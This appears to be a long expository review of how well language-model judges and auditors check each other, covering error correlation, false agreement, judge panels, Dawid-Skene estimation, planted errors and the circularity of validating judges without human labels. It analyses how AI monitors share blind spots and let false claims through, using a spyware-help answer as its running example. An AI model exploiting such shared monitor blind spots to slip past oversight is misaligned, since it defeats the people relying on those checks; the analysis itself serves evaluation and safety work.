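Consider only false claims, such as the claim that the monitoring-app answer is safe. Let E₁ be 1 when the judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the auditor. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA, and the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is FA − p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for FA gives:

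FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from error correlation.

Suppose the judge accepts 5% of false claims and the auditor accepts 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the judge accepts 50, and the auditor objects to 45 of those, or 90%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, the share of false claims both accept rises by 0.4 × 0.22 × 0.30, or 2.6 percentage points, where 0.22 and 0.30 are the standard deviations of the judge's and auditor's errors. Both models then accept 31 of the 1,000 claims, and the auditor catches only 19 of the judge's 50 mistakes.

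| Error correlation | Both accept the false claim | Judge's mistakes that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 12% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here, because at that value the auditor accepts every false claim that the judge accepts. A more independent auditor is no improvement if it is much less accurate. For example, an auditor that accepts 25% of false claims and has a correlation of only 0.2 with the judge also produces a false-agreement rate of 3.1%.

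### Does an auditor from another model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets on subjects ranging from simple facts and popular misconceptions to film reviews. The researchers compared nearly every pair of models on each dataset.

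The researchers obtained each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked if a claim was true and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones by the model's internal activations. With the models' own answers, both members of a pair accepted 30% of false claims on average, largely because many models answer "Yes" too readily. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, the rate was 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for answers). The less accurate probe in a pair caught only about 40% of the other's mistakes.

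The researchers used mass-mean probes, which are based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which are ordinary logistic regressions.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
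| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families reliably lowered the correlation but hardly changed false agreement. About half of false agreement comes from the p₁p₂ term, which a lower correlation doesn't change. Two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate and appeared only in mixed pairs, which made mixing look worse. Without them, the two kinds of pair still had similar rates of false agreement, at 9.8% and 8.9% with mass-mean probes and 8.4% for both with logistic probes.

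Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more by measuring a particular pair on labelled data than by checking who made the models. Song's study of code and document reviews supports this, since most of the benefit of a mixed pair disappeared when it was compared with two reviews by the stronger model. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, and they suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text the other wrote.

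### Catching shared mistakes by contradiction

Measuring false agreement normally requires reference labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some of it exists. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share a mistake, whichever claim is true. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, and it is a minimum for the false-agreement rate.

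Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the false-agreement rate is 10%. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish these shared flips from correct answers, because the same verdicts would be correct if the true and false claims in each pair were swapped.

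With the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. These figures are inflated because models that answer yes to nearly everything often contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets that had suitable opposites, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

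The floor is least useful for consistent models, which developers would most want to use. An auditor could test the claim that the monitoring-app answer gives usable help with spying, and then the claim that it gives none. If the legal warning misleads both models, both will reject the first claim and accept the second, so the floor will be zero. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims, since accepting both is then correct.

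### Nine judges worth about two

If one auditor shares the judge's mistakes, a larger panel might seem safer. The benefit depends on how correlated the panel's errors are. Suppose k judges' errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. For n independent judges, it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

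n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to nine judges from seven model families. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judge labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also used. The reference label for each pair was the majority verdict of 100 people.

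The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges, and an unlimited number to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The equivalent number was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and on RewardBench. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

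All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs and were right about 290 of them, or 90.9%. If judges of the same ability made independent mistakes, their unanimous answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli also simulated majority votes by judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes. These panels were right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel.

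Panels still beat the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs, according to Kohli's reported individual error rates. A developer who has no labels and can't tell which judge is best gains about 4.5 points from a majority vote. But a developer with labels can usually do as well or better by choosing the best judge.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
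| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge using the same items on which it was compared with the panel. This slightly inflates the best judge's score, though probably not enough to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including Dawid-Skene estimation, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Kohli concludes that the correlation is the obstacle, whatever the voting method. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more optimistic in *JudgeMoE*. Their method learns from human-scored examples how much weight to give each of six small judges on each item, and it uses the full spread of probabilities behind each score. Across 16 combinations of dataset and scoring scale, its correlation with human scores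 was on average 0.04 higher than the best single judge's, and higher in 12 of them. On the ten combinations for which they originally designed it, the advantage wasn't statistically significant. Choosing judges for variety didn't help here either. A trio from three different families did worse than a trio that included two of Google's Gemma models.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

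When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but on the first leaderboard accuracy had a larger effect. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss. Sharing a company adds 2 percentage points. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy, since two accurate models would both give the right answer where the key is wrong and both be marked wrong.

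Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, even after adjusting for the similarity that accuracy alone would produce. If the trend continues, replacing a judge and its auditor with better models will reduce the errors each makes, but the auditor will miss a larger share of the judge's remaining errors.

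Correlated errors also distort scores when a judge grades weaker models. Suppose a judge answers 80% of the questions on a four-option test correctly and grades a model that answers 60% correctly, marking each answer correct if it matches the judge's. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 48% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 3%, so the model would score 51%, which is too low. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they are both right on 55% of questions and share a wrong answer on 9%, so the model scores 64%, which is too high.

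When Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers as the answer key, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a judge built on Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

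Self-preference may partly have the same cause. A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would give itself, and its own outputs contain more of those answers than any other model's do. Excluding the judge from a leaderboard doesn't solve this, because models that resemble it still benefit. Each of the nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured resemblance on multiple-choice questions, where writing style plays no part, but models that make similar mistakes may also write alike, so a preference for familiar style could still contribute.

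### Confident mistakes that stronger judges repeat

A judge model that works differently from an ordinary one might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They compared it with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four models graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies on separate criteria, with human ratings as the reference labels.

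The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts on each of seven test sets, 84 in total. The three language models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about 50%, a figure that already allows for habits such as harsh grading. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 79.8%.

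In a cascade, a cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. Confident mistakes that both judges share remain. Cascades that started with Jev and used the inexpensive models as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cutoff with hindsight.

Some of these "mistakes" may be defensible. On the six test sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. The judges also gave lower grades than the humans on most of the test sets. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, clearer criteria could remove errors that a stronger auditor can't.

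Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, varied the auditor while keeping the evidence fixed. Two models quote passages for or against a claim. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to support, and a program turns the approved findings into a verdict. If there are none, the procedure abstains. The researchers compared the procedure's errors on 300 real-world claims with those of single judges. They measured error consistency, which is how often two verdicts are both right or both wrong, corrected, as in Cohen's kappa, for the overlap that their accuracies would produce by chance.

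The procedure's errors matched those of the auditor's model more than those of the model that proposed the findings. When Qwen 3.5 27B proposed the findings and the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B audited them, the procedure's error consistency was 0.62 with the 9B model as a single judge and 0.34 with the 27B model as a single judge. Two versions of the procedure with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models had proposed the findings.

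An auditor from a different model family was no more independent of the judge. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the auditor, error consistency with the 27B Qwen judge was 0.54, compared with 0.43 when the Qwen model audited its own side's findings. The difference could be due to chance, but greater independence would have lowered the number. As single judges, the Gemma model and the larger Qwen model had an error consistency of 0.78, while the two Qwen models had only 0.52. Both larger models often answered "not enough information" where the human fact-checkers had reached a verdict. In one case, the claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described them without giving their names. The 9B Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the two larger models answered "not enough information".

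The procedure improved the 27B judge most when the auditor was the smaller, more decisive 9B model. Wherever the procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the judge's. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186 out of 300, the same number the 9B model got right on its own.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some claims are harder than others, and this alone produces correlated errors. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If all the claims are equally hard and the models' mistakes are independent, both models accept 1% of the false claims. If half of the claims are easy and neither model ever gets them wrong, each model must accept 20% of the hard half. Even if their mistakes on the hard half are independent, both models accept 0.5 × 0.2² = 2% of all the false claims, and the error correlation is 0.11. For a correlation of 0.4, the mistakes would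 have to fall within about 22% of the claims, with each model wrong on 46% of those.

Whether difficulty explains the observed correlations depends on whether we mean difficulty for people or for models. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human raters disagreed, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. On items where at least 80% of the raters agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.7. Gorbett and colleagues, however, suspect that shared difficulty is important, and give popular misconceptions and misleading wording as examples. The two views are compatible, since a claim can be easy for people and hard for every model. But calling such a claim difficult explains little unless we know why all the models find it hard.

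Errors in the reference labels can also make models appear to share mistakes, but they are probably not the main cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula above, 30 such models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of items flagged as having possibly wrong answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Labels are less certain on questions of judgement, like those Rao and Callison-Burch used, so label errors could explain more of the shared mistakes there.

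Shared training is the most common explanation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found that errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. Those figures overstate how alike the models are, because forecasts of the same events are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they know.

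Other evidence supports a role for training but doesn't show which parts of it matter. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. Both effects are small compared with the gap between the 42% agreement they observed and the 13% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it. Developers also train models on each other's outputs. For example, the published training code for Perplexity's Decider uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and Rao and Callison-Burch compared Decider with judges that included a close relative of that model.

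Shared habits are the easiest cause to observe. Many of the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested answered yes too often, and the larger fact-checking models abstained too often. A developer may be able to correct such habits with a different cutoff or a clearer prompt. If both models lack a fact or have learned the same misconception, a new prompt is less likely to help, and the correct information has to come from elsewhere. No study here varied only the training data, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown.

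### Checking against sources and tools

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether judges agree on fewer wrong answers when they have a source. Three small judges, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, decided whether short factual claims were true, first from memory and then with a trusted reference text. Half of the claims were true, and the researchers had made the other half false by changing a number or a name. The table shows the results for changed numbers, averaged over ten test sets of 300 claims each. A check is one judge reading one claim with its reference.

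| Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check claims on which judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check claims the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on left 20.1% of false claims accepted, the same share that all three judges had accepted from memory. Looking up every claim that the majority accepted took about the same number of checks and removed all the false ones. But it left rejected claims unchecked, so the 42% of true claims that the majority had rejected from memory stayed rejected. This rule suits a setting where accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one.

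JuryProbe tests whether the claims a panel accepts need to be checked against sources. It uses false claims with known labels to measure how correlated the judges' mistakes are, and whether all the judges accept a false claim more often than independent errors would predict. If both figures exceed fixed limits and a significance test rules out chance, every claim that the majority accepts is checked. For changed numbers and names, the panel exceeded the limits every time, so JuryProbe did the same as checking all accepted claims. For claims that contradicted themselves, it correctly did not send the panel's accepted claims to be checked, which avoided looking up 28% of the claims. Checking everything against a reference raised the share of these false claims that the judges accepted from 1.3%, when they judged from memory, to 13.8%, probably because they compared each claim with the reference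 and overlooked its internal contradiction.

The perfect scores for changed numbers are a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the false claim. Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, with published abstracts as references. Without the abstracts, all three small judges accepted 10 of the claims, and a panel of larger models from the same families accepted 21, which fits the finding that more capable models share more errors. With the abstracts, no false claim was accepted by all three small judges, and a majority of the larger models accepted only 2. The small judges' remaining mistakes were correlated, so the abstracts helped mainly by making each judge more accurate.

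When a basic keyword search supplied the references instead, it found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. The share of false claims that judges accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%. Judges with poor evidence apparently reject most claims, whether they are true or false.

Giving models sources also can't fix a misreading they share. In the fact-checking study, every model had the same evidence, and two of them still made nearly the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues also replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing models quoted that passage as a refutation, which the 9B auditor accepted and the larger Qwen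 model rejected.

Tools such as a calculator or a program that runs code can settle a question without relying on either model's memory. The evidence that they reduce false agreement is mostly indirect. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a survey which found that models can correct their own answers when they get reliable outside feedback, but found no fair demonstration that they can generally do so without it. In their procedure, a program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the evidence, but it couldn't detect that the React 365 passage was irrelevant. Programmed rules can also cause mistakes. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 8% to 11%, and the auditor agreed that these refuted it. A rule then blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a year.

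When no source or tool can settle whether a verdict is right, people have to check some of the verdicts on which the models agree. They can choose these at random or start with the most doubtful. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. This method requires access to the models' activations and labelled data to train the probes. A classifier trained to find false agreements worked well on the dataset it was trained on but much less well on new ones, in some cases worse than chance.

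## Can a judge be validated without human labels, or is that circular?

Tests without human labels can show that a judge is bad, but they can't validate it. A judge that contradicts itself has given at least one wrong verdict, and a judge that misses a planted error has a weakness. Passing both tests is only weak evidence that its verdicts on ordinary answers are right. A second model's approval adds little unless somebody has validated that model. Validation against human labels can also be circular if the judge's verdicts influence the labelers.

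### Who checks the auditor?

Suppose an auditor confirms 90 of a judge's 100 verdicts. This is reassuring only if the auditor rarely confirms wrong verdicts, which has to be checked too. A third model could check it, but that model's error rate is also unknown. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls such sequences "infinite monitoring chains". The developer can estimate how often the judge is right if the chain ends at an outside reference, such as human labels, a program's test result or a trusted source. If it ends at an unchecked model, the developer knows only that the models are consistent with each other. The 90 confirmed verdicts may all be right, but the auditor would also confirm them if it shared the judge's mistakes.

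*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that the task gets simpler along the chain, which makes the regress look less hopeless. Choosing the better of two essays, for example, is easier than writing one. But judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at solving JudgeBench's coding problems than at judging answers to them.

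Even without labels, we know that if two judges give different verdicts on an item with one correct verdict, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel builds an alarm on this logic. For every possible number of correct answers of each kind, it checks whether both judges could meet a required accuracy. If they never could, at least one judge falls short, though the alarm can't identify which. The consistency floor, which uses a claim and its opposite, relies on similar logic.

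The paper's example has 25 MT-Bench comparisons, graded by GPT-4 and by a panel of the benchmark's own researchers. The two graders disagreed on 9, so one of them must have made at least five mistakes. Measured against human experts, they made 11 and 10 mistakes. Counting disagreements gave such a low minimum because both graders were wrong about at least six of the same comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel also reports the stronger result that the two graders can't both have been right more than half the time on each kind of verdict (a win for either chatbot, or a tie). The published counts don't support this, because both graders could be above 50% on all three if the correct verdicts were 7 wins for the first chatbot, 13 for the second and 5 ties.

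Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, accept that nobody knows whether a judge is reliable without comparing it with humans, which costs the money the judge was meant to save. To find a use where this may not matter, they had several judges grade the material from human evaluations that two other teams had repeated with contradictory results. The judges agreed strongly with each other and with one of the two repetitions, which Huidrom and Belz take as a reason to trust that one. This is a reasonable way to choose between them, but only if the judges and the human raters they agreed with didn't share a bias, such as a preference for longer texts.

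### What each check brings in from outside

Label-free checks differ in how much they know about the right answer.

| Check | Outside information | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | None | Unstable verdicts |
| Order swap | The order of the answers shouldn't matter | Order bias |
| One rule alone, then within a set | Both verdicts should follow from the same rule | Contradictory verdicts |
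| A second model's verdict | None, unless it uses a source or tool | An error by at least one model, if they disagree |
| Dawid-Skene estimation | An assumption about how errors are related | Estimated accuracy, if the assumption holds |
| Planted errors | Which version of an answer is worse | The share of those errors the judge misses |
| Degraded texts | The intended order of quality | Whether scores fall as the damage increases |

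Order swaps and repeated runs take little effort and are worth doing, but a judge can pass both and still have a large bias. Soumik measured an order bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, while the preference for formatted text ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on the same scale. A developer who only swapped the answers would have missed the formatting bias.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found a contradiction that neither test would detect. A chatbot had told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it checked the answer against only a rule prohibiting regulated advice. It found no violation when it checked the same answer against all of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for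 its models, which includes that rule. The judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set of rules, and every model tested became less consistent as the set grew.

A reader can see without a human label that one of the two melatonin verdicts is wrong, but deciding which one requires interpreting the rule. Liao and colleagues made judges more consistent by training them further and by writing clearer rules, but a judge could also become consistent by missing the violation both times. Training a judge on an auditor's preferences has the same limit, because the auditor supplies no outside information.

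### Planting errors

A tester who makes an answer worse on purpose knows which version deserves the lower score. For example, the tester could take a reply that declines to help someone read a partner's messages and insert instructions for hiding a monitoring app. A judge that still returns SAFE fails the test. This method still depends on a person deciding that such instructions are harmful, but that one decision can cover hundreds of test items.

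*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, large test of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote the answers to include one of 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong number, a spelling mistake or an ignored instruction. Students checked the rewrites and kept 1,884 that deserved a lower score. The test also included 516 rewrites with changes that didn't warrant a lower score, such as paraphrases.

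The table shows how often two of the judges reacted to a change. In the first two rows, a reaction is a changed score. In the last two, the judge also had the original answer as a reference, and a reaction is any score below full marks.

| Judge and prompt | Writing errors | Factual errors | Ignored instructions | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, basic prompt | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
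| GPT-4 Turbo, with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference | 97% | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |

The last column shows that Llama 3 70B, which otherwise looks like an excellent judge, withheld full marks from nearly everything. In the first row, GPT-4 Turbo reacted to 43% of the writing errors but also to 29% of the harmless changes, so many of its apparent catches may have been random changes in the score. With the rubric, it reacted to fewer harmless changes but missed more real errors. In some cases the judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

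These judges are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2026, the judges that Chen and colleagues tested changed their verdicts for only about a third of the edits that should have changed them. Judges do much better when the planted failures are blatant. At MagicSchool, all 21 judges caught every synthetic failure after the company made them stricter about raising a flag, and Russell reports that the catch rate even rose for 8 of them.

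Planted errors measure a judge's recall only for the kinds of error that the tester thought of. If a model writes the errors, the test will also leave out any misconception that the model shares with the judge, because a model can't deliberately plant an error that it doesn't recognise as one. An auditor from another company would probably miss these errors too. Testers can partly fix this by including real failures that people found in the judge's past work.

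### Degrading texts step by step

A single planted error tests whether the judge notices a drop in quality. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether scores track several degrees of damage. Their model rewrites a good reference text at six damage levels, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe fabrication). It doesn't check verdicts, despite the paper's title. The grading method under test then scores every version. If its scores for levels 0 to 5 are 9, 8, 8, 5, 3 and 1, they have a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the intended order.

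The researchers applied this to seven automatic measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, in many configurations. To test whether the damaged texts could replace human ratings, they calculated two correlations for each configuration: one between its scores and the damage levels, and one between its scores and human ratings of real outputs. They then calculated how well these two sets of correlations agree across configurations. This "meta-correlation" is 1 if the measures rank in the same order on both.

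| Task | Meta-correlation across generator models and prompts |
|---|---|
| Questions about Czech and Slovak topics, original language | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| The same kind of questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| English reading comprehension | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| English news summaries | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation from English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |

The method can therefore work very well or hardly at all, and the choice of generator matters. Translation from Czech to Ukrainian scored up to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues say this is partly an artefact, because ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters by default, so some of the measures were obviously broken and easy to rank last.

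Eigler and colleagues consider circularity critical mainly when the model that damages the texts is also the judge under test. They avoided this because none of their seven measures is a judge model. Anyone who uses the method to test judges will face the problem, and the error correlations between model families suggest that using a different model to damage the texts would only reduce it. The method also needs human ratings to establish that it works on a given task, so the researchers recommend a small pilot with human labels for each new task.

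### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The first part is to run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is ambiguous. The second is to compare the judge with expert humans, using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are fine. The third is to use several judges. Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score, and at least two different models for each output.

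Only the comparison with experts brings in outside information. Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review. A growing gap between two judges would be a warning, but if both decline in the same way, they will go on agreeing. Following the advice to split up the criteria can also change the failure rate even if the answers stay the same, an effect that Google's reasoning about polish doesn't cover. Judges in the study by Liao and colleagues were stricter when they checked one rule at a time.

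### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Dawid-Skene estimation, which dates from 1979, seems to escape the regress. It estimates how accurate each judge is from nothing but their verdicts. It works in four steps:

1. Give each answer the label that most judges chose.
2. Treating those labels as correct, estimate how common each label is and how often each judge returns each verdict for it.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each answer, so that verdicts from better judges count for more.
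4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities stop changing.

A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose judges A, B and C label answers safe or harmful, each is equally accurate on both kinds, and their mistakes are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If pᵢ is a judge's accuracy, cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, and aᵢⱼ is the share of answers on which judges i and j agree, then:

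2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. The solution for A is:

c_A = √((2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1))

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then c_A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. These accuracies determine how much weight each verdict gets. If half of all answers are harmful, and A calls an answer harmful while B and C call it safe, the probability that it is harmful is 49%. A simple majority vote would also call it safe, but would not show how close the decision was.

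The equations also have a second solution in which all three judges are wrong more often than right. The verdicts can't rule it out, so the user has to assume that the judges are mostly right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to judge models, chooses between the two solutions by matching the labels to the majority vote. It also states the method's most important assumption, which is that once the true label is fixed, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's.

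Shared errors violate that assumption. In the second column below, A is as accurate as before, but B and C are only 70% accurate and nearly always make the same mistakes.

| | Independent errors | B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of A, B and C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 70%, 70% |
| A and B agree | 74% | 66% |
| A and C agree | 66% | 66% |
| B and C agree | 62% | 95% |
| Estimated accuracy of A, B and C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 67%, 97%, 97% |

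The method now ranks the best judge last. More data wouldn't help, because the agreement rates would be the same if A were right 67% of the time and B and C 97%. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. That is right if B and C share their mistakes but wrong if they agree because both are excellent, and only outside labels can distinguish the two cases.

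Real judges are closer to the second column. In the panel that Kohli studied, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these pairs, the judges saw a contradiction that the human majority didn't. This helps explain why Dawid-Skene estimation improved that panel's verdicts so little. The method also treats each score on a scale as a separate category. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality is continuous, this leaves an error that doesn't disappear as the number of items grows.

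### How model validation can make a benchmark easier

The most direct evidence of circularity comes from *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, a November 2026 study of grammar benchmarks in English, French and Dutch. A language model gets a sentence pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence meant to be acceptable. Some pairs have bad labels because native speakers disagree with the benchmark writer, and finding these pairs normally takes many people.

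The researchers used 348 English sentence pairs with about 20 human raters each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. They counted a label as bad if half or fewer of the raters chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked the pairs, both by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5.

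| Checker, English pairs | Agreement with the human majority | Bad labels found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 94% to 95% | 9% to 20% | 21% to 36% |
| Models rating each sentence | 81% to 90% | 38% to 52% | 9% to 19% |

The agreement of 94% to 95% is about what a checker would get by approving every label, which would have matched the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs. The models found more of the bad labels when they gave ratings, but they also raised many false alarms. On F1, which combines the last two columns, no model matched a panel of three people in either language, though the English comparison is uncertain because it rests on only 19 bad labels. In French, the models that chose a sentence did better and found 38% to 46% of the bad labels, compared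 with 50% for one person. When the researchers told the models which sentence was supposed to be acceptable, the best F1 in each language was slightly above a single person's but below the panel's.

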